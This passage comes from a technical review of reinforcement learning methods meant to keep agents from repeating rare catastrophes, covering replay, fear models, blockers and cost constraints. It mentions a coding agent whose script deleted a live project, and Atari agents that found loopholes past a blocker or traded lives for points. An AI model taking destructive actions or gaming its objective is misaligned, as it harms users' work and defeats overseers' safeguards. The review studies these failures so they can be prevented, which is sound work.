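The Atari scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Adding rank-based replay to DQN raised the median over 49 games from 48% to 106% and improved scores in 41 of them. For Double DQN, a stronger successor, the proportional version raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128% and reached the level of uniform replay after 38% of the training time. These were the best published results at the time, though they came from a single training run per game.

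In a smaller experiment closer to the problem of rare mistakes, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training images for five of the ten digits from a handwriting dataset. A network trained with prioritized sampling did nearly as well on the full test set as one whose loss gave the rare digits a weight of 100, even though the sampler had no information about which digits were rare. Errors on those digits shrank more slowly, so the sampler kept sampling them often. Prioritizing examples by error can therefore replace a weight based on rarity, at least while the network still gets the rare examples wrong.

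### Surprise is not severity

Suppose the buffer holds a million transitions, one of which is a failure, and every ordinary transition has an error of 0.01. With α = 0.6, each ordinary transition adds 0.01^0.6 ≈ 0.063 to the sum in the formula for P(i), and together they add about 63,000. The table shows how often the sampler draws the failure, excluding new transitions that are waiting for their first replay.

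| Error on the failure | Draws relative to uniform replay | Average gap between draws, in batches of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clipped) | 16 times | 2,000 |
| 1,000 (unclipped) | 1,000 times | 31 |
| 0.01 (already predicted) | 1 time | 31,250 |

The Atari agents could never have reached the middle row because DQN, for stability, clips both rewards and temporal-difference errors to the range from −1 to 1. The agent therefore treats a 1,000-point loss the same as a one-point loss. Schaul and colleagues suspected this clipping was why the rank-based and proportional versions performed similarly. Rank-based sampling with their setting of α = 0.7 would draw the top-ranked failure about 4,800 times as often as uniform replay, whether its error was 1 or 1,000.

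The bottom row applies once the network has learned to predict the failure. The harm is unchanged, but the priority has dropped to that of any other transition. That's reasonable if the only aim is accurate predictions, but less so if later training can damage the prediction, because the priority can't rise again until the sampler next draws the failure. At the uniform rate, that takes an average of 125,000 steps of play. After a million steps, the failure leaves the buffer.

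The importance weights remove most of the remaining extra emphasis. A transition's influence on the average gradient, relative to uniform replay, is (N·P(i))^(1−β). For the clipped failure, this is about 5 when β = 0.4 and exactly 1 when β = 1. Because β reaches 1 by the end of training, the method is then minimising the same average loss as uniform replay, in which a one-in-a-million failure has a weight of one millionth. Prioritization mainly changes how fast the network minimises that loss. When Schaul and colleagues applied the full correction throughout training on a few games, learning started more slowly than with uncorrected prioritization, but was still better on average than with uniform replay.

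"Prioritized Experience Replay" also considers treating good and bad surprises differently. It suggests favouring outcomes that were better than expected, since a step can go wrong in many ways and right in few. A designer worried about catastrophes would want to favour outcomes that were worse than expected. The paper's preliminary experiments with treating the two differently were inconclusive.

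### The loss behind a sampling rule

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved that any uneven sampling rule has the same average gradient as uniform sampling with some other loss. The reason is that a transition's average contribution is its probability of selection times its gradient, so a designer can move a factor from one to the other. For prioritized replay with squared error, the equivalent uniform loss is proportional to

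|δ|^(2 + α − αβ)

When β = 1, the exponent is 2 and the loss is ordinary squared error, which the average outcome minimises. For smaller β, the exponent is above 2 and the minimum moves towards the outliers.

We can apply this to the previous section's example, a one-in-100,000 catastrophe with a reward of −100,000 and a true expected value of −1. If k is the exponent, q the chance of the catastrophe and C its cost, the network settles on a value of −x where the two outcomes pull equally hard:

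(1 − q)·x^(k−1) = q·(C − x)^(k−1)

| Value learned with α = 0.6 | β = 1 | β = 0.4 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full errors | −1 | −21 | −75 |
| Errors clipped to 1 | −0.00001 | −0.00021 | −0.00075 |

Uncorrected prioritized replay makes an agent more cautious about a rare disaster if the errors are not clipped and the agent can't tell in advance when the disaster will strike. If it can tell, it learns a value of −100,000 for the dangerous situation, and the priority falls as before. The extra caution is a side effect that depends on α and β, which designers tune for speed. Clipping reduces caution by far more than uncorrected replay increases it, because it makes the catastrophe count 100,000 times less.

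Fujimoto and colleagues regard prioritized replay's pull towards outliers as a defect and blame it for the method's poor record in simulated robotics. On the hardest of their robot tasks, a walking humanoid, adding prioritized replay to a standard algorithm lowered the score from 6,438 to 5,629. Their corrected version, which samples all experiences with small errors uniformly and limits the gradient from large errors, scored 7,856. Uniform replay with the equivalent loss scored 8,266, a difference within the margin of error, so the gain came from the changed loss, not the sampling.

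On ten Atari games, the sampling itself did matter. The corrected version beat ordinary prioritized replay in nine, while uniform replay with the equivalent loss did worse than ordinary prioritized replay in six. Two procedures with the same average gradient can differ in how much the gradient varies between batches, and Fujimoto and colleagues showed that a well-chosen sampling rule reduces that variation. The difference is large for a lone failure, because giving it a weight of 1,000 produces one very large step every 31,250 batches, while replaying it 1,000 times as often produces an ordinary step every 31 batches.

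### Later tests against uniform replay

Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, found no version of prioritized replay that consistently beat uniform replay when the agent chose its own actions. One of their tests was a chain of 50 states with a single reward at the far end, where prioritization ought to help most. It helped when the agent only had to estimate values for a fixed policy and stored a separate value for each state. The advantage shrank when a neural network estimated the values, and it disappeared when the agent also had to learn which way to move.

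When a neural network estimated the values, the simplest version of prioritized replay made the estimates worse early in training. Panahi and colleagues think the sampler drew the rewarding transition so often that the network also raised its estimates for neighbouring states. Those inflated estimates created new errors, which led to more replay. Replaying a failure heavily could presumably cause a similar overgeneralization, lowering the estimated values of safe neighbouring states. The importance weights in Schaul and colleagues' full method prevented this early rise in error. Basing the targets on an older copy of the network also prevented it, but slowed the spread of correct values along the chain.

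Panahi and colleagues' closest test to a rare, severe penalty was Cliffworld, a grid in which each step carries a penalty of 1 and falling off a cliff carries a penalty of 100. The best path runs near the edge. Over 100 runs per method, no prioritized variant learned faster on average than uniform replay, in Cliffworld or in three other control problems. In individual runs, agents with uniform replay periodically collapsed to poor performance, even late in training, and agents with standard prioritized replay did so somewhat less. The most stable agents prioritized experiences by a learned estimate of the expected error instead of the latest error, which is noisier. This is some evidence that the replay method affects whether an agent keeps away from a known danger, but Panahi and colleagues did not report how often the agents fell.

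### Which transitions to keep

A sampler can only replay what the buffer still holds. Most buffers discard the oldest transition first, so a failure disappears after a fixed time however serious it was. In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, Isele and Cosgun (2018) added a long-term memory to the usual buffer and compared four rules for what it should keep:

- **Surprise** keeps the transitions with the largest temporal-difference errors.
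- **Reward** keeps those followed by the largest total reward or penalty.
- **Distribution matching** keeps a random sample of everything so far.
- **Coverage** discards transitions that have many close neighbours in memory.

Isele and Cosgun trained a simulated car on five kinds of road intersection, one after another, with 10,000 transitions for each. With the surprise and reward rules, the car forgot how to handle earlier intersections. Distribution matching and coverage both prevented this. Distribution matching did slightly better, and it was also the best rule in a grid world and on handwritten digits. They suggest that surprise failed because the largest errors come from situations the network has not yet learned, which are of little use for preserving what it has learned.

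The reward rule is the closest of the four to ranking by severity, since it treats a large penalty the same as a large reward. Isele and Cosgun attribute its failure to the memory holding the big outcomes without the steps that led to them. A memory of catastrophes would need those earlier steps too, because in the September accident the decision the agent should learn to avoid came before the first file disappeared.

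Distribution matching has an obvious weakness for catastrophes. It assigns each transition a random number and keeps those with the highest numbers, so after t transitions, each one has survived with probability

min(1, |B| / t)

where |B| is the size of the memory. If the memory holds 1,000 transitions out of a history of a million, a lone failure has one chance in a thousand of still being there. The rule came out ahead in tests where every task had equal training time and equal importance. When Isele and Cosgun gave the car 2,000 steps of practice at right turns and then 25,000 at crossing a six-lane road, coverage preserved the right turns better. They note that coverage favours outliers and rare events, which may include failures that other rules would lose. It still keeps a failure for being unusual, so a harmless oddity has the same claim to a place. A designer can also reserve space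 for dangerous states in a separate buffer, whatever rule governs the rest.

### Ranking by risk

Some researchers include risk when setting replay priority. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a simulated driving agent that receives a risk cost as well as a reward. The cost is nearly always close to zero, with occasional spikes that uniform replay would rarely revisit. The agent learns to predict each signal separately, and a transition's priority combines the two prediction errors. This keeps errors on everyday driving from masking errors on risk. But because the priority still depends on prediction error, a dangerous moment's priority falls once the agent can predict its cost.

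Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making*, instead base the replay probability on measured risk, using quantities such as the time until two vehicles would collide if nothing changed. This measure doesn't depend on the network's predictions, so the priority stays high after the agent has learned from the event. It also picks out near misses, which are much more common than crashes. Their system reduced collisions by up to 92%, but it also includes a second network that corrects unsafe actions and a set of rules that forbid some manoeuvres, so we can't tell how much the replay contributed.

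Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, are the most explicit about using replay to change which actions the agent learns to choose, not just how fast it learns. Their sampler favours actions whose rewards vary widely, and for each such action it mostly replays the worst outcomes so far. They don't correct for the resulting bias, so the agent learns as if bad outcomes were more common than they are. They prove that learning still converges if the replay probabilities converge, and that the agent can learn to choose a less variable action with a lower average reward.

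Szlak and Shamir tested their agent on two grids. In one, some squares gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and a penalty of 100 with probability 0.4, an average gain of 20. An ordinary agent walked straight through them. Replaying a square's worst outcome in half of its training updates would lower its apparent average to −40, and their agent took the longer way round. In the other grid, one move in ten went in a random direction, and their agent kept away from a cliff edge that the ordinary agent walked along. Two older risk-averse methods each solved only one of the grids.

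This kind of priority lasts because the variability of an outcome doesn't shrink as the agent learns to expect it. But the method needs many visits to the same situation to estimate this variability, and those are easy to get in a grid of 24 squares. A coding agent almost never sees the same folder twice, so it would need some way to pool similar situations, which would group harmless near-matches with the failure.

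### Replay in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models usually doesn't use replay. In GRPO, each attempt at a task is a rollout, and its advantage is its reward relative to the group average. Training uses the rollouts for one update, then discards them. Generating rollouts takes the most compute of any part of training, so several research teams have tried to reuse them.

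In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) store individual rollouts and draw them with the same formula as Schaul and colleagues, using the size of the advantage as the priority and α = 0.5. They tested this on mathematics problems, where each attempt is either right or wrong. In a group of eight, a lone failure again has an advantage of −2.65, while every attempt in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1 or −1. The lone failure is about 1.6 times as likely to be replayed as an attempt from the evenly split group. A lone success among seven failures gets the same boost, because the priority ignores the sign. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are identical and the method drops the group, so a mistake that the model makes every time never enters the buffer.

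The method raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points on three models with up to 4 billion parameters. At the largest size, the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs, and two simpler forms of replay scored lower than no replay.

The main obstacle is that a language model changes quickly during this kind of training, so a stored rollout soon stops resembling anything the current model would write. Yoo and colleagues got their best results by deleting rollouts after ten training steps. When they kept rollouts for 60 steps, accuracy for the middle-sized model fell from 16.6% to 15.3%, below the 15.8% it reached without replay. Ten steps is 5% of their 200-step runs, which is far too short to preserve what a model learned from an accident.

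An old failure also loses its effect because GRPO limits how far one rollout can change the model. Under Yoo and colleagues' settings, a bad rollout stops lowering a token's probability once the model is 20% less likely to produce that token than it was when it generated the rollout. Replaying the same deletion script a thousand times would therefore do little more than replaying it until that limit is reached, so further improvement has to come from new attempts.

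*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) avoids stale rollouts by storing only the task. When a task comes up again, the current model makes 16 new attempts at it. The buffer accepts tasks with a success rate between 25% and 75% and favours those nearest 50%, because the training signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training at first but then levelled off, and in two of three comparisons ordinary training eventually reached a plateau about 2 points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect they reused tasks too aggressively. They also warn that a model trained only on tasks of medium difficulty can get worse at those it has already mastered, which is why they mix in fresh tasks.

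The buffer's rule would exclude most catastrophes. If an agent deletes a live project in one attempt out of 16, its success rate on that task is 94%, which the buffer treats as too easy. Yoo and colleagues' method would give the failed attempt a very high priority, but only for ten steps.

A developer could instead keep a task in the buffer based on how much harm a failure would do, regardless of the success rate, and run the attempts in a disposable copy of the environment. When all 16 attempts succeed, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them, so the replay serves as a recurring test. If the mistake reappears in some of the attempts, training on it resumes. But at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 attempts would include a failure only 1.6% of the time.

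## A separate model that remembers danger

Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops producing examples of it, and the old ones eventually drop out of the replay buffer. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) describes how the agent then forgets the danger. The value network keeps training on safe experience. Because it uses the same parameters for every situation, those updates also change its estimates for dangerous situations, and no examples remain to correct them. Eventually the agent causes the catastrophe again, relearns to avoid it from the new examples, and then starts to forget again.

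A large penalty doesn't break this loop, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with its transition. Keeping every transition only delays the problem, since failures become a smaller share of the data as safe steps accumulate. An agent with a separate table entry for each situation would not forget, but such tables are impractical for anything as varied as camera images or folders.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same dependence on stored data in agents that learned four parking tasks one after another. When training moved from perpendicular to diagonal parking, two of the three learning algorithms quickly got worse at perpendicular parking. The third, SAC, kept the skill as long as its replay buffer held enough old samples.

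### The Adventure Seeker game

Lipton and colleagues built a small game to show the loop in isolation. The player stands on a hill at a position s between 0 and 1, and each turn moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward for each turn is s, so higher ground gives a larger reward. The episode ends if the player falls off either end of the hill. Each episode starts with the player somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

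The solution is to go right until some point near the top and turn back whenever noise carries the player past it. An agent that always walks right from the middle falls after about 50 turns with a total reward of around 37, while one that hovers at 0.9 collects 0.9 every turn as long as it stays up. DQN quickly finds a good policy, but with further training it collapses into always moving right. It drifts that way because the reward increases to the right everywhere the agent still goes, and it has no recent experience of the edge.

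### How intrinsic fear works

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the fear model F, which estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. It has the same architecture as the value network apart from its output. Training runs as follows:

1. The agent plays as usual and stores its transitions in the ordinary replay buffer.
2. When an episode reaches a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states into a safe buffer. The number k is the fear radius. If the episode was shorter than k, all its states count as dangerous.
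3. After every turn, F trains on a batch that is half danger states, with the label 1, and half safe states, with the label 0.
4. The value network trains on an ordinary batch, but with a penalty from F in its target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty and rises gradually from zero early in training. If the step ends the episode in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. Lipton and colleagues omit the discount factor γ from the longer formula, although they include it in their definition of ordinary Q-learning.

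The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The value network can still forget, and the agent can still drift towards a catastrophe. But the penalty now starts k steps before the catastrophe, so the agent can relearn to avoid it without reaching it.

Equal sampling also keeps F from being a true probability. Suppose that one step in 10,000 falls within the fear radius of a catastrophe, but in one kind of situation the rate is one in 1,000. In the balanced batches, that situation appears ten times as often with the danger label as with the safe one, so F learns to output about 0.91. The sampling has the same effect as weighting each danger example about 10,000 times as heavily as a safe one, however much harm the catastrophe does. Severity enters only through λ, which is the same for every catastrophe.

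### A limit on the lost reward

An agent with this penalty might avoid places where it ought to go. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward it can lose that way. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model is accurate, and that the best policy π* spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. If π̃ is the best policy under the penalty and η is the average true reward per step, then

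η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The reason is that π* would pay at most λε per step in penalties, and π̃ must do at least as well as that.

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, the value used for Adventure Seeker, the same ε allows a loss of up to 0.4 out of a possible 1. The guarantee is only useful if good policies rarely enter danger states. That seems a reasonable assumption for a car near a cliff. But if an agent's job includes clearing out old folders and F classifies every deletion as dangerous, ε is large and the bound guarantees very little.

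### Results on toy problems and Atari games

For the Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe.

| Environment | Fear radius | Result compared with DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 | No falls after at most 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | 20 | Far better |
| Asteroids | 5 | Higher score, fewer lost lives |
| Freeway | 5 | Learned to score, while DQN never did |
| Seaquest | 5 | Higher score, similar rate of lost lives |

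The Adventure Seeker result is impressive for so little data, since 14 falls yield only about 70 danger states. The Seaquest result is weak. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent found a way of playing in which losing lives earned more points. Their setting of λ = 0.5 would allow this. Passing through five danger states and dying reduces the agent's reward by about 3 units, so if a step can earn up to 1, a few extra hits would make up for losing a life.

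Cart-Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, shows why the radius matters. With a short radius, some runs lasted for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, F signaled danger only in the last five moves, when the pole could no longer be saved. In the better runs, F often produced values between 0.1 and 0.5, which presumably let the agent tell mild danger from certain disaster.

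Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often, as prioritized replay does with surprising ones. This did no better than plain DQN, though they give no figures. The reason is probably that extra replay mostly teaches the network about the final step. What it learns there then has to spread back to earlier steps through the network's own estimates, whereas the fear model labels all the steps leading up to the catastrophe at once.

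### Blocking the action instead of penalising it

Intrinsic fear works only after the agent has experienced the catastrophe a few times. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent even the first one. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A network called the blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold to catch every catastrophe, even though this caused some false alarms.

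The experiments used three games, each with an invented catastrophe. The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Changing the agent's action at the last moment was enough to avert each one. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

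For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but had no blocker after the human phase. In Pong, the penalty exceeded the best possible score by 46 points, so no score could make up for a catastrophe. The agent still caused dozens of catastrophes over 16 million frames, and its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero. The Space Invaders comparison is a less fair test of penalties, because reward clipping limited the penalty to one point.

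To find out why the Pong agent kept attempting catastrophes, Saunders and colleagues counted how many an agent attempted under the blocker once the agent had mastered the game. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled actions from its policy or always took the most likely one.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
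| Random choice | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Likeliest action | 0.079 | 0 |

Always taking the likeliest action would have stopped the attempts if random choice were the cause, but it made them more frequent while the agent was learning. Switching off learning reduced the attempts both when the agent chose actions at random and when it always took the likeliest one, which is strong evidence for forgetting. The probability that the network gave to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3, even though this agent received a penalty for every attempt.

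The blocker avoids the problem because its parameters stay fixed while the agent learns. It also works with other agents. In Pong, it stopped every catastrophe by agents of different designs, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

But a fixed blocker can't adapt when the agent finds something new, and an agent in training tries so many things that it is likely to find the blocker's mistakes. Road Runner has a known loophole in which dying at the right moment lets the player repeat an easy level for more points. An early blocker prevented the usual version, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It walked along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there for its pursuer. The blocker had presumably seen too little of that part of the screen, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes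 correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

### How many labels the blocker needed

The Pong blocker learned from 120 labelled catastrophes. The agent produced one for every 166 frames at first, and the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, so the total time was

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

Collecting the examples was quick because the agent was incompetent. After it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that careful would have taken the person about 110 days. Modern language-model agents are much closer to the careful agent, since they start out knowing how to do most of their work.

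In a shorter version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues (2018) report that labelling 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours. They estimate that a person would have needed 125 hours to supervise the whole of training, though at that pace five million frames would take 500 hours.

Human blocking also requires an environment slow enough for a person to step in. The script in the September accident deleted about 540 files a second, so a person or a blocker would have had to read it before it ran, notice that it followed junctions, and stop it then.

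### Separate buffers and longer warnings

More recent robotics work still uses a separate model to remember danger, but usually corrects the action instead of only penalising it. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a safety critic, a network that predicts whether the robot will stay on its feet for the next H steps. If an action would lower the predicted safety too much, a safety layer makes roughly the smallest change to the action that prevents this. The policy itself also learns to propose actions that need little correction.

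Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers for the reason Lipton and colleagues gave. As the robot improves, it falls less often, so falls would become rarer in a single mixed buffer, and a critic trained on it would forget what leads to them. Unsafe transitions make up four fifths of each batch, compared with half for intrinsic fear. Ju and colleagues reduce the weight of an unsafe state by a factor of 0.95 for each step it precedes the fall, since the robot might still have recovered. To guard against overconfidence, they train five critics and average the most pessimistic 40% of the predictions.

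They compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier predictor of falls, while random pushes disturbed the robot:

| | Ju and colleagues | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures, flat ground | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Missed failures, uneven ground | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms, flat ground | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, uneven ground | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Steps of warning, flat ground | 30 | 12 |
| Steps of warning, uneven ground | 25 | 17 |

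Ju and colleagues call a missed failure a false positive because "safe" is their positive class. The critic catches more falls, and earlier, but it raises more than four times as many false alarms. The percentages are best used only to compare the two predictors. Ju and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of about 60% for both, which is hard to reconcile with error rates this low.

Setting the horizon H involves the same choice as setting the fear radius. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps the critic was harder to train and became too cautious on unfamiliar ground, which lowered the robot's returns and sometimes even its success rate. With a moderate horizon, the robot fell less often with the full system than without a safety layer. The experiments were all in simulation and varied the horizon but not the buffers, so the benefit of separate buffers is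 supported only by the argument above.

*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a similar critic for robot arms. When the critic predicts a failure that a person would have to clear up, a separate recovery policy takes over.

Even an accurate predictor of failure may do little good if interrupting the agent makes its work worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes a language-model critic that interrupted another model, Qwen-3-8B, when it expected a wrong answer to a multi-step question. The best version scored 54.0, compared with 53.0 for a simple rule that allowed interruptions only after the fifth step, and every version did worse than leaving the model alone. However, that test counted all errors equally. Interruptions that spoil an occasional answer could still be worthwhile if they also prevent the loss of somebody's project.

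Failure data can also do harm if it is used to train the wrong part of the agent. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) studies robots that learn by imitation. Adding collisions to the data that the policy imitates often makes the policy worse. The paper's method uses collisions only to lower the estimated value of hazardous places, and the policy imitates only successful runs. This reduced collisions without lowering the success rate.

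### Looking up similar failures

Miao (2026), in *Learning From Failures*, keeps the failures themselves and consults them whenever the robot chooses an action. The method, Failure Episodic Memory Alert (FEMA), stores the last few steps of every episode that ended early in a fall or collision. At each new step:

1. The policy proposes several candidate actions, usually five or ten.
2. FEMA retrieves stored states that lie within a set distance of the current one and keeps those with the worst outcomes.
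3. It scores each candidate by its distance from the retrieved failures, minus an estimate of its risk.
4. The robot takes the candidate with the highest score.

FEMA measures distance in an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes for each situation and action. The network learns the embedding by predicting how badly each stored step turned out. Those steps all come from failures, so the network learns which failures were worse but has no harmless examples to learn from. The distance limit is therefore the main safeguard against treating harmless actions as dangerous because they resemble stored failures. On a simulated hopping robot, a limit of 0.03 worked well. At 0.01, FEMA found too few matches to help much early on, and at 0.50 it made the robot so cautious that its best score fell substantially.

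Across twelve combinations of algorithm and simulated robot, FEMA improved sample efficiency by 33% on average, with gains from 2% to 62%. Sample efficiency measures how fast the robots learned, not whether they repeated particular failures. Episode lengths give some indication of how often they failed. In one stretch of 100,000 steps, a humanoid's average episode lasted 829 steps with FEMA and 431 without, which is about 120 episodes instead of 230, so the robot must have fallen less often. Miao did not test whether the robot stayed safe after much further training.

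FEMA also needs many failures. It updates its memory after every 100 to 300 failures in most of the simulations, and after every 2,500 for a two-legged robot that learned to climb stairs in 4,096 parallel simulations.

### Could one example be enough?

None of these methods learned from a single failure. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) set out to use few examples, and used 38 dangerous sequences and 38 harmless ones, each three steps long. Their agent had to reach a goal along a pavement, and stepping into the road ended the episode without penalty. A memory network compared the agent's recent views with the stored sequences and subtracted reward when the match with the dangerous ones exceeded a threshold, so a low threshold would penalise even a loose resemblance.

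| Version | Average episode length (maximum 150) |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 |
| Older method, comparing single images | 61 |

The agents almost never reached the goal, so a longer episode mostly means the agent stayed out of the road. The lower thresholds helped a little, but the strictest did not help. The agent without fear earned no task reward and the other versions averaged 0.001 or less, so we can't tell whether fear interfered with the task.

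The older method failed because it gave a small penalty at every step, so the agent did best by ending the episode as soon as possible, which it could do by walking into the road. A danger model whose output never quite reaches zero can also make a catastrophe attractive if the catastrophe stops the penalties. Intrinsic fear partly guards against this by applying the full penalty λ to the catastrophe itself.

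Fitting one example would be easy. With a fear radius of 5, a single accident puts five states in the danger buffer, and balanced sampling would show them to the fear model thousands of times. What the model would learn from them is much less certain. In their analysis, Lipton and colleagues use an existing result from learning theory that limits the expected error of a fear model trained on N examples:

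error ≤ 3,200 × (d + ln(1/δ)) / N

Here d measures how flexible the classifier is, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. Even for a very simple classifier (d = 1) at 95% confidence, the limit stays above 100% until N reaches about 12,800. Such limits are usually far too high, and intrinsic fear did well on Adventure Seeker with about 70 danger states. But the state in that game is a single number, so the five states before a fall already show where the edge is.

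After the September accident, a fear model could separate the danger states from the safe ones by the junctions, but also by many other properties, such as the project's name, the word "mirror" or the date. Ten thousand safe deletions in other projects would rule out common properties, such as being a large folder, but not the project's name, which appears in none of them. Ruling out the name would take either a second accident in another project or some safe deletions in the original project. Whether one accident is enough to identify the junctions as the danger therefore depends a good deal on which safe examples accompany it, and on whether the agent's description of a folder mentions junctions at all.

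The methods also need a way to recognise a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear can do this afterwards, from a lost life or a fall, but a blocker needs a person to recognise the danger beforehand. Saunders and colleagues suggested that people could also explain what made an action catastrophic, which might reduce the number of examples needed. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes this idea further. It prompts a model with one image of a robot at work and a written constraint, such as avoiding a wine bottle, and has the model judge whether the image shows a failure. Touching the bottle counts as a failure, and so does a bottle already lying on its side.

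A written rule of this kind can replace many labelled failures, because the model can already recognise a bottle tipping over. For the deletion agent, the rule might be that a script must never delete anything outside the folder it was meant to clear. A model could apply that rule without an example of an accident, if it could recognise that a junction leads outside the folder.

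## Penalties, constraints and tail-risk objectives

A designer can also change what the agent tries to maximize. The simplest change is to add the large penalty discussed earlier, which gives a catastrophe the right average weight but makes the agent's estimates noisy.

### Why large penalties are noisy

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a car learning to overtake. An ordinary trip earns a reward between −1 and 1, and an accident earns −r. If a reckless policy earns 0.1 more per trip but causes one accident in a million trips, r must exceed 100,000 to make its expected reward lower than that of the safer policy. They conclude that r must be much larger than 1/p to keep the accident probability below p, however much extra reward a riskier policy earns on ordinary trips.

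A penalty r that occurs with probability p has a mean of pr and a variance of p(1 − p)r². If r = 1/p, the mean is 1 and the variance is about 1/p. The average over n episodes then has a standard error of about 1/√(pn).

| Accident probability | Variance | Episodes for a standard error of 0.1 | Expected accidents in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 100 million | 100 |
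| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 100 billion | 100 |

The agent needs about a hundred accidents to estimate its average accident penalty to within about 10%, however rare accidents are. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies the average and its error by the same factor. It also makes ordinary rewards harder to learn from, because it adds variance while theirs is at most 1. Training procedures often reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, roughly the reward the agent would expect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

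Liu and Feng (2022) make the same point about gradients in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. As an event gets rarer, the noise in the gradient grows relative to the signal. They proved that training only on the critical events can reduce the variance in proportion to how rare those events are, which would be a millionfold reduction for one event in a million. However, the proof assumes that gradients are about as large in ordinary episodes as in critical ones. With a huge penalty for accidents, nearly all the variance comes from the accidents, so dropping the ordinary episodes would remove very little of it. The agent would need to train on more accidents, which in practice means simulated ones.

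Guarantees from online learning, the theory of choosing actions while still learning their rewards, weaken in a similar way. They limit the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with always taking the best single action. The limit usually grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards. When Exp3, a standard algorithm, chooses between two actions for T steps, its average regret per step is at most about 3.1 times the range divided by √T. If rewards run from −1,000,000 to 1, that limit falls to 0.1 only after about a thousand trillion steps. Capping the penalty would shrink the range, but somebody would then have to catch the overly risky actions that the capped penalty doesn't deter.

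### Setting a limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning records harm as a separate cost instead of subtracting it from the reward. The agent maximizes its expected return J_R (the total reward in an episode) while keeping its expected cost J_C at or below a limit d. A common way to train it is to maximize

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

and to adjust the multiplier λ after every batch of episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

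Here Ĉ is the average cost in the batch and η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for violations. λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and can fall once the agent is below it, so the designer chooses an acceptable amount of harm instead of guessing the penalty that would achieve it. But at any moment the method is equivalent to a penalty of λ per unit of cost, so it has the same difficulty with rare events.

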